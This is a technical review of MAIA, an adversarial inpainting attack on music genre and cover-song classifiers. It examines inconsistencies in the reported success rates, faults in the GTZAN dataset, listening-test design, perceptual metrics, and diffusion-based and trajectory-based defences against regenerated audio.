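The 15.6-point gain from white-box access is probably too large to be chance, but the 4.4-point gain from inpainting might be chance. Hung and colleagues tested their genre classifier on 290 clips. If Liu and colleagues used the same number, the 95% margins of error are about 5.6 points for the gain from access and 4.6 points for the gain from inpainting. These margins assume that each attack used different clips. The attacks used the same clips, so the real margins may be smaller.

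### Success rates that don't match the accuracies

Liu and colleagues report white-box MAIA success rates of 93.5% for cover songs and 94.5% for genre in their text, but 92.8% and 93.5% in their table. Their project page also gives 92.8% for cover songs. With the figures from the text, white-box access raises the success rates by 13.4 and 16.6 points, so the discrepancy hardly matters.

The mismatch between success and accuracy is far larger. If Liu and colleagues counted every test clip, a success rate of 93.5% leaves the classifier with an accuracy of 6.5%. If they counted only the clips it got right before the attack, the accuracy is 5.4%, assuming the others stay wrong. They report 46.6%. The same thing happens with every attack:

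| Attack on genre | Reported success | Accuracy this implies | Reported accuracy | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 84.6% | 13–15% | 55.1% | 33.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 89.1% | 9–11% | 51.2% | 38.2% |
| MAIA, white-box | 93.5% | 5–7% | 46.6% | 43.7% |
| NES | 65.7% | 28–34% | 70.4% | 15.0% |
| ZOO | 72.4% | 23–28% | 65.4% | 21.0% |
| MAIA, black-box | 77.9% | 18–22% | 60.1% | 27.4% |

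The last column is the fall in accuracy divided by the original accuracy of 82.8%. It's a net figure, because an attack can also turn a wrong answer into a right one by accident. But even if white-box MAIA had corrected every clip the classifier first got wrong, it would have overturned only 64% of the correct answers.

In all six rows, the reported success rate is 50 to 51 percentage points higher than the share of correct answers lost. No ordinary definition of success would produce such a constant gap. Liu and colleagues might have attacked only some of the clips and measured accuracy on all of them, but then the share attacked would have to differ between methods, at about 47% with white-box MAIA and 23% with NES.

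The two measures differ by nearly the same amount for both attacks, so the gain from white-box access is similar on each. White-box MAIA leads black-box MAIA by 15.6 points in success rate and by 16.3 points in correct answers lost. Proportionally, however, the white-box attack is 1.2 times as effective by success rate and 1.6 times as effective by answers lost. Overturning 44% of correct answers is also much less alarming than overturning 93.5%.

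There are smaller doubts about the scores before the attack. The 82.8% is the mean that Hung and colleagues reported over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so Liu and colleagues may have reused that figure instead of testing their own copy of the classifier. They give an mAP of 0.845 on SHS100K, but Feng Liu and colleagues, who built CoverHunter, report 0.858 or 0.875 on that collection, depending on the size of the embedding, and 0.845 on another, Da-TACOS. The match with the Da-TACOS score could be a coincidence if 0.845 was a new measurement. With a starting score of 0.858, the fall under white-box MAIA would be 43% instead of 42%.

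Reviewers may have noticed some of this, but their comments aren't public. ISMIR (2025), the society whose conference accepted MAIA, publishes anonymous reviews of accepted papers unless the authors opt out. For example, the conference page for *Expanding the HAISP Dataset* (Morris, Newman and colleagues, 2025) has full reviews, including reviewers' answers about whether the paper gives enough detail to reproduce the results. The page for MAIA (Liu and colleagues) has only an abstract and subject tags. The conference also limited papers to six pages of technical content, which may explain some of the missing details.

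### What it means to fool a cover-song system

CoverHunter doesn't assign labels, so a success rate based on misclassified samples has no fixed meaning. One sensible alternative is to count an attack as successful if the top-ranked recording is not a cover of the query. Feng Liu and colleagues report how often the top result is right, and recommend this measure for uses such as detecting copyright infringement. On SHS100K it was right for 93.1% of queries, so the other 6.9% would count as successes before any attack.

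With this definition, a 92.8% success rate and an mAP of 0.488 are possible together, unlike the corresponding genre figures. In the example with two covers, suppose the attack moves them from first and fourth place to second and fifth. The top result is now wrong, but the query's score falls only from 0.75 to 0.45. Liu and colleagues could also have counted a success when no cover reached the top ten, or when the similarity fell below some threshold, and each choice would give a different rate.

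However the rate is defined, it is surprisingly high for a local attack. A four-minute song contains five of CoverHunter's 45-second chunks, and three inpainted gaps can affect at most three of them. If one of the untouched chunks still matches a cover well, the system finds the cover. Liu and colleagues must have filled more gaps than this, attacked shorter excerpts, or relied on songs with only one good match.

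A genre example on MAIA's project page has three fillings, at 5.0, 12.0 and 18.0 seconds, that total 1.2 seconds and change the clip's classification from 89% blues to 67% jazz. If these figures are the classifier's averages over three ten-second segments, the untouched last segment can be at most 33% jazz, so the first two must average at least 84%. A single 0.4-second filling would then have to make the first segment at least 68% jazz. This isn't impossible, but the quality scores beside the clip are white-box MAIA's averages on cover songs, so the example may be only an illustration.

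### The faults in GTZAN

*The GTZAN dataset* catalogues well-known faults in GTZAN, which Bob Sturm found by fingerprinting the 1,000 clips, identifying most of the songs and listening to them. There are 50 exact repeats and another 21 clips that repeat a recording. Judging by last.fm listeners' tags, 93 clips have the wrong label. Sturm estimates that a perfect genre classifier would agree with GTZAN's labels only about 94.5% of the time.

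One Queen recording appears in GTZAN under both metal and rock. An attack that makes a classifier label the metal copy as rock counts as a success, although rock is also one of the recording's labels.

The choice of artists may matter more. All 100 blues clips come from nine artists, and more than a third of the reggae clips are by Bob Marley. A classifier trained on an artist's clips can recognise the voice or the recording style instead of the genre. When Sturm made sure that no artist appeared in both the training and test sets, the accuracy of five classifiers fell by 7 to 25 points, and one of them was no longer significantly better than two simpler ones.

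Hung and colleagues used a filtered version with 443 clips for training, 197 for validation and 290 for testing. The total of 930 is the number left after removing the 68 repeats and two distorted clips that Sturm left out of his own cleaned version, so the mislabelled clips probably stayed in. Liu and colleagues don't say which clips they attacked. Several of their rates can't come from a single pass over 290 clips. For example, they report 93.5%, but 271 successes would round to 93.4% and 272 to 93.8%. They may have averaged several runs or used a larger set, which could include clips the classifier was trained on.

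These faults probably don't explain the gain from white-box access, because both versions of MAIA attack the same classifier. If 5.5% of the clips had labels so doubtful that any attack changed them, removing those clips would raise the gain on genre classification from 15.6 to 16.5 points.

The faults do make the attack's success harder to interpret. Kelly and Chockler found that classifiers for GTZAN can still give the same label when the input is a mixture of selected frequencies that doesn't sound like music. Their five-frequency attack also matched black-box MAIA's 78% success rate without a generator. They tested five other classifiers and counted only clips that those classifiers had labelled correctly, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. Still, a success rate near 78% on GTZAN may reflect fragile classifiers more than a strong attack.

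### What changes along with access

Black-box MAIA finds the critical segments by silencing, then uses CMA-ES to search GACELA's latent variable. White-box MAIA finds them with Grad-CAM, then takes gradient steps on the audio samples. The white-box loss also has a term that keeps the filling close to the original, while the black-box search only optimizes for a higher classifier loss. The amount of inpainted audio may differ too, since one version can keep the top $p$% of the spectrogram and the other keeps a number of segments. Liu and colleagues don't report a version with any of these parts removed or exchanged, so the 12.7 and 15.6 points measure only the combined effect of the changes.

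NES and PGD allow a cleaner comparison, because NES can replace PGD's gradient with an estimate from queries and leave everything else the same. But Liu and colleagues don't give the noise limit for any baseline, and the results suggest that the limits differed or were high. By the earlier estimate, an NES step has only about 3% of the effect of a PGD step under the same limit. The reported rates would then mean that 3% of PGD's effect is enough to fool the classifier on about two thirds of the clips, while the full effect fails on 15%. Clips could vary that much, but a simpler explanation is that NES used louder noise, or that the noise was loud enough to confuse the classifier in almost any direction. Adding random noise of the same loudness would test this, as Prinz and Flexer did with their instrument classifier.

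The gain also depends on the budgets. Ten iterations are very few for Carlini–Wagner, which ran for fifty steps in Bhattacharya and colleagues' tests. The white-box baselines would probably be stronger with more iterations, and the black-box ones with 10,000 queries instead of 1,000. Results at two fixed budgets can't show whether black-box MAIA would eventually catch up, but plotting the success rate after every query and every gradient step would.

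White-box MAIA also had an advantage in tuning. Liu and colleagues chose its two loss weights by attack success and sound quality, and they don't mention using separate clips for this or tuning the baselines in a similar way. But listeners rated white-box MAIA's clips higher than black-box MAIA's, so the gap between them might widen if both attacks were equally audible.

### An experiment that would isolate access

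To measure the value of access, researchers could cross both ways of choosing segments with both ways of searching. This gives four attacks. The figures in the table are invented to show how to read the results:

| Choice of segments | CMA-ES search | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|
| Silencing | 60% | 70% |
| Grad-CAM | 62% | 76% |

The published comparison covers only the top left and bottom right cells, which differ by 16 points in this example. Across all four cells, using gradients in the search adds 10 points on segments chosen by silencing and 14 on segments chosen by Grad-CAM, an average of 12. Choosing segments by Grad-CAM instead of silencing adds 2 points without gradients in the search and 6 with them, an average of 4. The two averages add up to the full 16. An attacker who could see the gradients but had to choose segments by silencing would still gain 10 of the 16 points.

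All four attacks would use the same generator and search the same latent variable, with the same number and length of gaps. Otherwise, the gradient search could do better because it can change individual samples, which CMA-ES cannot do through GACELA. The gradient search would hold GACELA's phases fixed during each update. For each clip, all the attacks would start from the same first filling. A result would count only if the classifier had labelled the original correctly and the altered clip stayed under the same audibility limit.

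The random controls suggested earlier would fit into the same table, with randomly chosen segments as a third row and randomly drawn latent variables as a third column.

Such a test needs more clips than the 290 in GTZAN's filtered test set. If two attacks disagree on 16% of clips, with one succeeding alone on 10% and the other on 6%, detecting the 4-point difference four times out of five takes nearly 800 clips. A test on 290 clips would be enough to confirm a gain of 15 points from access, but it could easily miss a gain of 4 points from better segments.

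## Whether listeners notice the change

Almost any attack can fool a classifier if it's allowed to ruin the recording, so success rates mean little without evidence of how the clips sound. Liu and colleagues describe MAIA's changes as largely imperceptible, which could mean that listeners can't tell the altered clip from the original, that it sounds undamaged to someone who hasn't heard the original, or that people still recognise the genre or the song.

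Inpainting can make a clip noticeably different from the original without audibly damaging it or changing its meaning. Anyone who plays a blues clip before and after inpainting hears different notes, but the altered version may sound fine on its own and still be blues.

Which of these matters depends on the attacker. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match. Viewers will put up with obvious cropping to see the fight, so only the content has to survive. Someone who hides a command to a voice assistant in an advertisement needs audio that doesn't arouse suspicion, but listeners have no original to compare it with. Gilmer and colleagues complain that many papers on defences assume the attacker's change must be hard to perceive, but don't name a real attack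 that requires this.

### Noise hidden under louder sounds

Noise attacks try to survive the comparison with the original. One way is to use auditory masking, in which a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. The 2019 speech attack in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* finds the loudest frequencies in each short window of the recording. From these it calculates a masking threshold $\theta(k)$, the level below which people can't hear an added sound at frequency $k$. If the noise has level $p(k)$, the attack penalises only the part above the threshold:

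$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(p(k)-\theta(k),\,0\big).$$

The penalty is the average number of decibels by which the noise exceeds the threshold. If the threshold is 40 dB at three frequencies and the noise is at 35, 45 and 50 dB, the penalty is (0 + 5 + 10)/3, or 5 dB. The attack first finds faint noise under an ordinary cap, then drops the cap and reduces the penalty while keeping the wrong transcript. It produced the chosen sentence for all 1,000 recordings.

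Qin and colleagues then gave online listeners one of three tasks, using the same 100 clips each time:

| Task | Clean audio or guessing | Masked noise | Older Carlini–Wagner noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hears noise in a single clip | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Picks the original from a pair | 50% | 66% | 82% |
| Judges a pair identical | 85% | 76% | 24% |

How often listeners noticed the masked noise depended on the question they were asked about the same audio. They noticed it an estimated 5% of the time in single clips, 11% when asked whether a pair was identical, and 32% when asked to pick the original. These estimates assume that a listener either notices the noise or answers as they would without it.

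What listeners notice in a clip also depends on the other clips in the session. When Qin and colleagues repeated the single-clip task with much noisier attacks included, only 6% of listeners heard noise in the clean recordings, compared with 19% before. They attributed the drop to the contrast with obviously noisy clips. Listeners might likewise be less likely to notice changes in an inpainted clip if they rate it alongside clips full of hiss.

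A masking threshold is of little use for inpainting, because the difference between the original and inpainted notes far exceeds it even if the new passage sounds perfectly natural.

### What the distance measures miss

The signal-to-noise ratio compares the energy of the original $x$ with the energy of the change:

$$10\log_{10}\frac{\sum_n x_n^2}{\sum_n (x'_n-x_n)^2}.$$

The log-spectral distance compares the two spectra frame by frame. One common form, in decibels, is

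$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(10\log_{10}\frac{|X(t,k)|^2}{|X'(t,k)|^2}\Big)^2},$$

where $|X(t,k)|^2$ is the original's energy in frame $t$ at frequency $k$, and $X'$ is the altered version.

Consider one frame with four frequencies, in which a chord has energies of 100, 1, 100 and 1. A generator might replace it with a clean chord at the other two frequencies, with energies of 1, 100, 1 and 100. Alternatively, a noise attack might keep the old chord and add hiss with an energy of 9 at every frequency. If the old and new sounds are uncorrelated, the measures come out as follows:

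| Change | Signal-to-noise ratio (higher is closer) | Log-spectral distance (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|
| Different chord, no hiss | −3.0 dB | 20 dB |
| Same chord with hiss | 7.5 dB | 7.1 dB |

Both measures give the hiss a better score than the new chord, although anyone would hear the hiss as a fault and the chord might fit the song perfectly. Turland and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by computing the log-spectral distance only in short windows at the edges of the gap, where the filling joins the recording.

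The Fréchet Audio Distance works on sets of clips. A trained audio model turns the audio into lists of features. The method then fits a normal distribution to each set, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and computes

$$\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big),$$

where tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With a single feature, this is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Means of 3 and 4 with standard deviations of 1 and 3 give 1 + 4 = 5.

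This distance never compares a clip with its own original, so it doesn't penalise a plausible new chord. But it could also be close to zero for an attack that turned every blues clip into jazz and every jazz clip into blues.

The values also depend on the feature model and the scale of its features. Multiplying every feature by ten multiplies the distance by a hundred. *Stable Audio 3* (Evans, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports distances of 0.03 to 0.10 for music inpainted by its diffusion models, using CLAP features. MAIA's distances are above 11 with features from MERT, a model trained on music, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

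Evans and colleagues compute the distance once for the gap and once for the whole recording, which helps distinguish a badly filled gap from a bad transition. Their smallest model had a distance of 0.086 on single gaps but 0.100 on whole recordings, and its transitions were less smooth in informal listening. Liu and colleagues don't say which part of the audio they measured.

### MAIA's test with 100 participants

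Liu and colleagues asked 100 people to rate how noticeable the changes were, from 1 ("highly noticeable") to 5 ("no perceivable difference"). The table shows the mean ratings beside the two distances, for cover songs first and genre second.

| Attack | Listeners' rating | Fréchet Audio Distance | Log-spectral distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, white-box | 3.1 / 3.2 | 12.64 / 15.32 | 2.10 / 2.20 |
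| Carlini–Wagner, white-box | 3.4 / 3.3 | 12.11 / 14.90 | 1.94 / 2.21 |
| MAIA, white-box | 4.0 / 3.8 | 11.25 / 13.85 | 1.58 / 1.94 |
| NES, black-box | 2.8 / 2.5 | 13.93 / 16.26 | 2.27 / 2.15 |
| ZOO, black-box | 3.0 / 3.0 | 13.51 / 15.90 | 2.12 / 2.05 |
| MAIA, black-box | 3.6 / 3.3 | 12.56 / 14.68 | 1.90 / 1.85 |

White-box MAIA has the highest rating on both tasks, at least half a point above Carlini–Wagner. Black-box MAIA is 0.2 points ahead of Carlini–Wagner on cover songs and level with it on genre. If each participant rated one clip per attack and the ratings had a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error for a difference between two attacks would be about 0.28. White-box MAIA's lead would exceed that margin, but black-box MAIA's lead on cover songs would fall within it and could be due to chance.

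That calculation needs assumptions because the paper leaves out most of the details of the test:

- The number of clips. Turland and colleagues found that ratings of inpainted music depended strongly on the excerpt, so 100 people rating three clips would mostly provide information about those three clips.
- The spread of the ratings. A mean of 4.0 could mean that everybody heard a slight difference. It could also mean that three quarters of the listeners heard none and the rest found the change highly noticeable.
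- The playback conditions. A phone's loudspeaker can hide a faint hiss that headphones reveal, which would favour the noise attacks.
- Whether participants heard the original. The wording of the top rating suggests a comparison, but the paper doesn't describe one.
- The rating of untouched clips. Dror and colleagues included the original segments in their listening test as a reference. Without one, it's hard to say how far 4.0 is from the rating of an unaltered clip.

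MAIA leaves most of each clip untouched, yet its Fréchet Audio Distance is only about a tenth lower than that of PGD, which adds noise everywhere. This may be because Liu and colleagues measured only the altered segments, or because MAIA replaced more audio than its description suggests. Liu and colleagues give no formula or unit for the log-spectral distance. If white-box MAIA's distance of 1.94 on genre is an average in decibels over whole clips, and the inpainted segments differ from the original by 20 dB, as the chords did, those segments take up about a tenth of each clip, or three seconds.

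### GACELA's test with eight listeners

The ratings look generous compared with those in an earlier test of the generator that MAIA uses. In *GACELA*, Marafioti and colleagues chose eight people who listened to music for at least four hours a week. They first heard a poor filling, a good but detectable one, and three other examples. The test clips lasted 4.4 to 9.5 seconds and had a filled gap, an added click, or no change. Listeners marked where they thought the fault began, then listened again and rated it from 0 (no issue) to 3 (not acceptable).

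| Clip | Marked as containing a fault | Mean severity, if marked | Mean severity, all clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 15.6% | 1.21 | not given |
| Inpainted | 84.7% | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| With a click | 99.9% | not given | 2.83 |

Marafioti and colleagues report a detection sensitivity of 6.9 for the fillings, on a scale where 1 is chance. The more common measure, $d'$, is the difference between the two detection rates after each is converted to a position on a normal curve. Chance is 0 on that scale, and $d'$ for the fillings is about 2.0. A listener with that sensitivity, comparing an inpainted clip with an untouched one, would identify the inpainted one about 92% of the time. For the masked noise in Qin and colleagues' speech clips, the 66% success rate in paired comparisons corresponds to a $d'$ of only about 0.6.

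These results can still be consistent with MAIA's. The eight listeners were listening for faults, so intently that they reported them in nearly one in six untouched clips. Their clips were also short, with the inpainted section taking up as much as 27% of the clip, and they could listen twice. MAIA's participants may have heard half a minute of music without knowing where to listen for a change.

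Listeners were also not much disturbed by the fillings they detected. The severity rating for these was 1.66, between "not disturbing" and "mildly disturbing", and less than half a point above the rating for faults that listeners imagined in untouched clips. The overall severity of 1.41 converts to about 3.1 on MAIA's scale. This conversion is rough because the questions were different, but it makes MAIA's scores of 3.3 to 4.0 look less surprising.

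Still, MAIA gets its fillings from GACELA and then steers them to fool a classifier. The term that keeps white-box fillings near the original may help a little, but nothing in the black-box search should make them sound better than ordinary ones. An attentive listener would probably find most of them. If a clip has three fillings and the listener has an independent 82% chance of noticing each, they miss all three less than 1% of the time. (The 82% is GACELA's detection rate after correcting for false alarms.)

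Part of the damage comes from reconstructing the phases. Marafioti and colleagues kept the original magnitudes in the gap and rebuilt only the phases, then scored the result on the same kind of automatic scale as Dror and colleagues, from 0 down to −4. Piano recordings averaged −0.23, and the more varied music, which included several instruments, averaged −0.62. Even if the magnitudes were perfect, rebuilding the phases could therefore leave a slight audible trace in a rock or blues clip.

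### Regenerated speech heard alone

Some evidence suggests that changing a latent representation damages speech less than adding noise to the waveform. In *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025), listeners rated five clips from each of several attacks on speech recognisers without knowing which clips were adversarial. The latent-space attack scored 1.35 to 1.75 points above its three competitors, which is a large lead, though the sample is small.

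Huang and Toda (2026) found more mixed results in *Attacking UTMOS*. UTMOS is a network that predicts how people would rate the quality of a speech recording. Huang and Toda tried to make it give good speech a low score while keeping the speech sounding good, and 14 listeners rated the altered speech from 1 to 5.

| What the attack changed | UTMOS score | Listeners' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.30 | 4.46 |
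| Waveform | 1.50 | 2.69 |
| Neural codec's latents | 1.36 | 3.11 |
| Mel spectrogram, turned into sound by a neural vocoder | 1.35 | 1.96 |

Attacking through the codec degraded the audio less than changing the waveform directly, but attacking through the vocoder degraded it more. A gentler waveform attack was rated 3.61, the highest of any altered version, but listeners still clearly preferred the originals. Using a generative model doesn't guarantee natural sound, so the lack of any quality measure for Bhattacharya and colleagues' codec attack is a more serious gap.

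### Automatic measures against human ratings

A month of listening tests is expensive, so researchers often rely on automatic measures. *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, by the team behind MAIA, tested several of them. Besides rating pairs, the 200 volunteers heard an original with two altered versions and chose the closer one, in 45,000 comparisons. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a measure ordered the clips exactly as these choices did. The correlation was 0.26 for the signal-to-noise ratio, 0.32 for the log-spectral distance, and 0.44 for the Fréchet Audio Distance on MERT features. MAIA reports the last two.

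The team's new model reached a correlation of 0.65, but it was trained and tested on the same six kinds of change, which included random noise, pitch shifts, speed changes and compression. None of the six was inpainting or noise computed to fool a classifier, so the correlations for MAIA's clips could be quite different.

In MAIA's table, agreement between the audio metrics and listeners' ratings is uneven. On cover songs, the log-spectral distance ranks the six attacks in the same order as the listeners. On genre, it ranks NES ahead of PGD and Carlini–Wagner, although listeners rated NES worst by half a point. The Fréchet Audio Distance agrees more closely overall, with one pair in the wrong order on cover songs and none on genre. However, each ranking covers only six averages, and averages over many clips are easier to predict than individual clips.

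The Fréchet Audio Distance is especially unreliable for short faults. In *InvFlowFD*, Ziv, Pogoda and Adi (2026) damaged ten-second music clips by pasting filtered fragments of each clip over itself, affecting at most 4% of the frames. Eight people compared clips with different amounts of damage. The correlation between the distance and their judgements was 0.43 with one reference collection and −0.87 with another, which means that with the second collection, the clips people liked less mostly scored better. Liu and colleagues avoid the choice of collection by using the original clips as their reference, but a measure this unreliable for short faults is a poor way to assess a half-second filling.

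Ziv and colleagues propose a replacement that needs no reference collection. It runs a trained music generator backwards, from the clip to the random noise that would have produced it, and measures how far the result is from ordinary random noise. Its correlation on the pasted fragments was 0.73. This seems promising for inpainting, although the test covered only six levels of damage and included no actual inpainted audio.

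An attacker can also fool any learned measure. Huang and Toda ran their attack in the other direction too, and produced badly degraded speech that kept a high UTMOS score. PESQ, an older speech-quality measure that doesn't use a neural network, tracked their listeners' judgments closely, with a correlation of 0.90 across individual clips. But PESQ compares each clip with its original, so it would have the same trouble with a different melody as the log-spectral distance. Liu and colleagues chose MAIA's loss weights partly by perceptual measures, so its scores on those measures may make it look slightly better than it is.

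### A listening test that would settle it

A better test would use five versions of each clip: the untouched recording, an ordinary GACELA inpainting, white-box MAIA, black-box MAIA, and Carlini–Wagner noise. The three inpainted versions would fill the same gaps. Separate groups of listeners would judge whether a clip sounds damaged, whether it differs from the original, and what it means, because anyone who has heard the original knows what to listen for.

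The listeners judging damage would hear each clip once, in one version, and say whether anything was wrong with the recording, without knowing that some clips were attacks. If they reported faults in 15.6% of the untouched clips, as GACELA's listeners did, detecting a rise of five percentage points four times out of five would take about 930 answers per version. A hundred people who each judged ten clips in every version would supply enough answers, and at 30 seconds a clip each session would last 25 minutes. Because answers from the same person or about the same clip tend to agree, the number of answers needed should be somewhat higher.

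The usual way to test whether listeners can hear a difference is an ABX test, in which a listener hears versions A and B and then decides which of them X repeats. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, fifteen audio researchers each did this with 12 pairs of speech clips, and their accuracy was not significantly above chance. But 180 answers have a margin of error of about seven points, so the listeners could have been slightly better than chance. A small group would be enough to test inpainting, since a difference in notes should be easy to hear.

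The group judging meaning would choose a genre for each clip. The researchers would compare these answers with those for the untouched version, rather than with GTZAN's labels, which are unreliable. For cover songs, people who know the song would say whether they still recognise it.

Recent studies report details of their listening tests that MAIA leaves out. The 112 participants in *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures* (2026) used headphones or loudspeakers at a fixed volume. Participants in *Audio Inpainting in Time-Frequency Domain with Phase-Aware Prior* (2026) all listened in the same quiet studio on the same model of headphones. Turland and colleagues (2025) played every excerpt twice to check whether listeners rated it consistently.

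The most useful comparison would be how often listeners find faults in MAIA's fillings and in ordinary ones. If the rates were equal, steering the generator would do no audible harm, and a better generator might make the attack hard to hear. Many more faults in MAIA's fillings would mean that the steering was damaging the music.

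## Defences and the detection of regenerated audio

Most published defences for audio models assume that the attacker has added noise to a recording. An inpainting attack may leave no noise to remove, and nobody appears to have tested a defence against one. Liu and colleagues did not test any defences against MAIA, although they end their paper by calling for "perception-aware defenses". The closest evidence comes from research on fake speech, speech recognition and images.

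### Removing the attack with a diffusion model

Purification cleans a recording before the classifier receives it, so the classifier needs no retraining. The defender adds some random noise, then uses a diffusion model to remove it, hoping to remove the attacker's noise as well. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) introduced AudioPure, which adapts the image defence DiffPure to audio.

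With $x$ for the original recording and $\delta$ for the attacker's noise, the first stage produces

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,(x+\delta)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of noise steps $t$ grows. The diffusion model then works back from $x_t$ to a clean recording, and tends to restore the speech or music and leave out the faint, irregular $\delta$.

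*Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition* (Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues, 2024) applied this defence to whole sentences. Carlini–Wagner noise had made a speech recogniser produce the attacker's sentence for 71% to 94% of recordings, depending on their length. Two noise steps out of a possible 200 cut that to zero. The defence works by masking $\delta$ with noise, since under the paper's noise schedule two steps add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.017, on a waveform that runs from −1 to 1, and shrink $\delta$ by less than 0.02%.

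Purification also obscures some of the speech. On clean recordings, the recogniser's character accuracy fell from between 78% and 86% to about 66%. On attacked recordings, purification removed the attacker's sentence, but accuracy recovered only to between 40% and 46%. Kühne and colleagues also used purification to detect attacks, flagging a recording if purifying it changed its transcript a lot. This caught at least 94% of attacks but also flagged about a fifth of the untouched recordings.

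### Purifying only suspicious recordings

Purification is riskier for a detector of fake speech, because it can remove the faint traces of synthesis that the detector relies on along with the attack. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kayhan and Yan, October 2026) proposes purifying strongly only when the detector's response looks suspicious. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) describes an earlier method that also adjusted the strength for each input, based on the size of the diffusion model's proposed correction.

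Kayhan and Yan's defence, DGAP, first purifies the recording $v$ lightly and compares the detector's "genuine" score $s$ before and after:

$$d(v)=s(v)-s(\hat v).$$

An attack on a fake recording raises this score, and even light purification tends to lower it again. The score of an untouched recording should barely change. DGAP sets its threshold at the average change, $d$, for untouched recordings plus a multiple of the standard deviation. If the average is 0.1, the standard deviation 0.2 and the multiple 2, the threshold is 0.5. A recording whose score falls from 3 to 1 has a $d$ of 2, so it goes through strong purification, while one whose score falls from 3 to 2.8 has a $d$ of only 0.2 and goes to the detector unchanged.

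The evaluation used 600 fake recordings, three detectors, and three white-box noise attacks. The table shows equal error rates. A detector's equal error rate is its error rate at the setting where it accepts fake speech as often as it rejects genuine speech, and guessing gives 50%. The attacked columns are averages over the three attacks.

| Detector | Untouched, no defence | Untouched, DGAP | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, fixed purification | Attacked, DGAP |
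|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 1.2% | 1.8% | 52.6% | 8.4% | 3.8% |
| RawGAT-ST | 1.3% | 1.7% | 22.7% | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| Res-TSSDNet | 2.2% | 2.8% | 48.7% | 25.2% | 18.8% |

DGAP did best overall of the ten defences compared, although Kayhan and Yan chose its settings using the same three kinds of attack it was tested on. It is also slow, taking 8 to 15 seconds on a professional graphics card to process an untouched recording and 31 to 52 seconds for an attacked one.

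These attackers didn't know about the defence. Kayhan and Yan also tested an attacker who did, and who included the whole procedure in the attack. This attacker kept the change in score just below the threshold, and DGAP flagged only about a third of the attacked recordings, compared with more than 90% before. The error rate on AASIST rose to 25.0%, while simply rounding the sample values gave a lower rate of 16.7%. On RawGAT-ST, the error rate was 13.3%, compared with 14.2% for fixed purification, a difference of one recording among the 120 fake ones in the test. The attack ran for only 20 steps, and a longer one would probably do more damage.

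### Why new notes are harder to remove

Suppose the blues clip has an average level of 0.1, and the attacker replaces half a second of guitar with different notes at the same level. The difference between the old and new waveforms is then about 0.14, eight times the noise that Kühne and colleagues added. The purifier would mostly reproduce the new notes, because they are the kind of sound it was trained to restore. Noise loud enough to mask them would also mask the rest of the guitar part. DGAP would also miss the change, since a filling that survives light purification barely changes the score.

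Results on images support the same conclusion. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, tested DiffPure on small photographs. Accuracy with DiffPure was 71.03% against a standard suite of noise attacks but only 21.56% against images from AdvDiff, the guided diffusion attack described earlier. Three other purifiers scored between 23% and 27% on the AdvDiff images. The team's own method, which blurs the picture and then restores it with a diffusion model, reached 37.66%. If some generated pictures actually show the wrong object, no purifier should restore the intended label, so the true gap between the two kinds of attack may be smaller.

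Purification could still stop some inpainting attacks. MAIA's black-box search ends as soon as the label changes, which may leave jazz scoring only slightly higher than blues, and then almost any disturbance could reverse the result. Dai, Wang and colleagues make this argument for images, because adversarial images tend to lie close to the classifier's decision boundary, whether they are made by adding noise or generated. An attacker could continue the search until jazz scored well above blues.

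A purification test would also help determine whether MAIA's white-box version leaves computed noise in the audio it inpaints. If light purification restored the correct label on most white-box clips but few black-box ones, much of the white-box attack's success would probably come from that noise.

### Checking a recording against earlier versions of the model

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Trajectory*, look for signs of an attack in the way a model's answer developed during training. Their detector, TRAIT, needs a saved copy of the model from each pass through the training data. It runs the recording through every copy and measures how far each one's scores are from the final model's:

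$$L_k=-\sum_i F_K(x)_i\,\log F_k(x)_i .$$

Here $F_k(x)_i$ is copy $k$'s score for label $i$, and $F_K$ is the final model. Suppose the final model gives an altered clip 0.9 for jazz and 0.1 for blues. An earlier copy with the same scores has a loss of 0.33, while one that gives 0.2 for jazz and 0.8 for blues has a loss of 1.47. An attack computed on the final model may work less well on the earlier copies, so the sequence of losses can look unusual.

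The difference is often too small to see directly. TRAIT compresses the sequence with a small neural network, converts the result into frequencies, and passes it to an anomaly detector trained only on untouched examples. The defender chooses in advance what share of untouched inputs will be wrongly rejected. With this share set at 0.5%, TRAIT caught more than 97% of examples from each of six noise attacks on spoken digits.

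The more relevant test used SMACK, which uses a generative model to change the rhythm and pitch of speech and had reportedly evaded earlier defences. Gao and colleagues trained the speech recogniser DeepSpeech 2 for 70 passes, saving a copy after each, and attacked it with 500 recordings, of which 87.6% succeeded. TRAIT detected 95.74% of the successful attacks at a false-rejection setting of 1%. This is the best available evidence that a defence can detect regenerated audio, although the target was a speech recogniser rather than a classifier.

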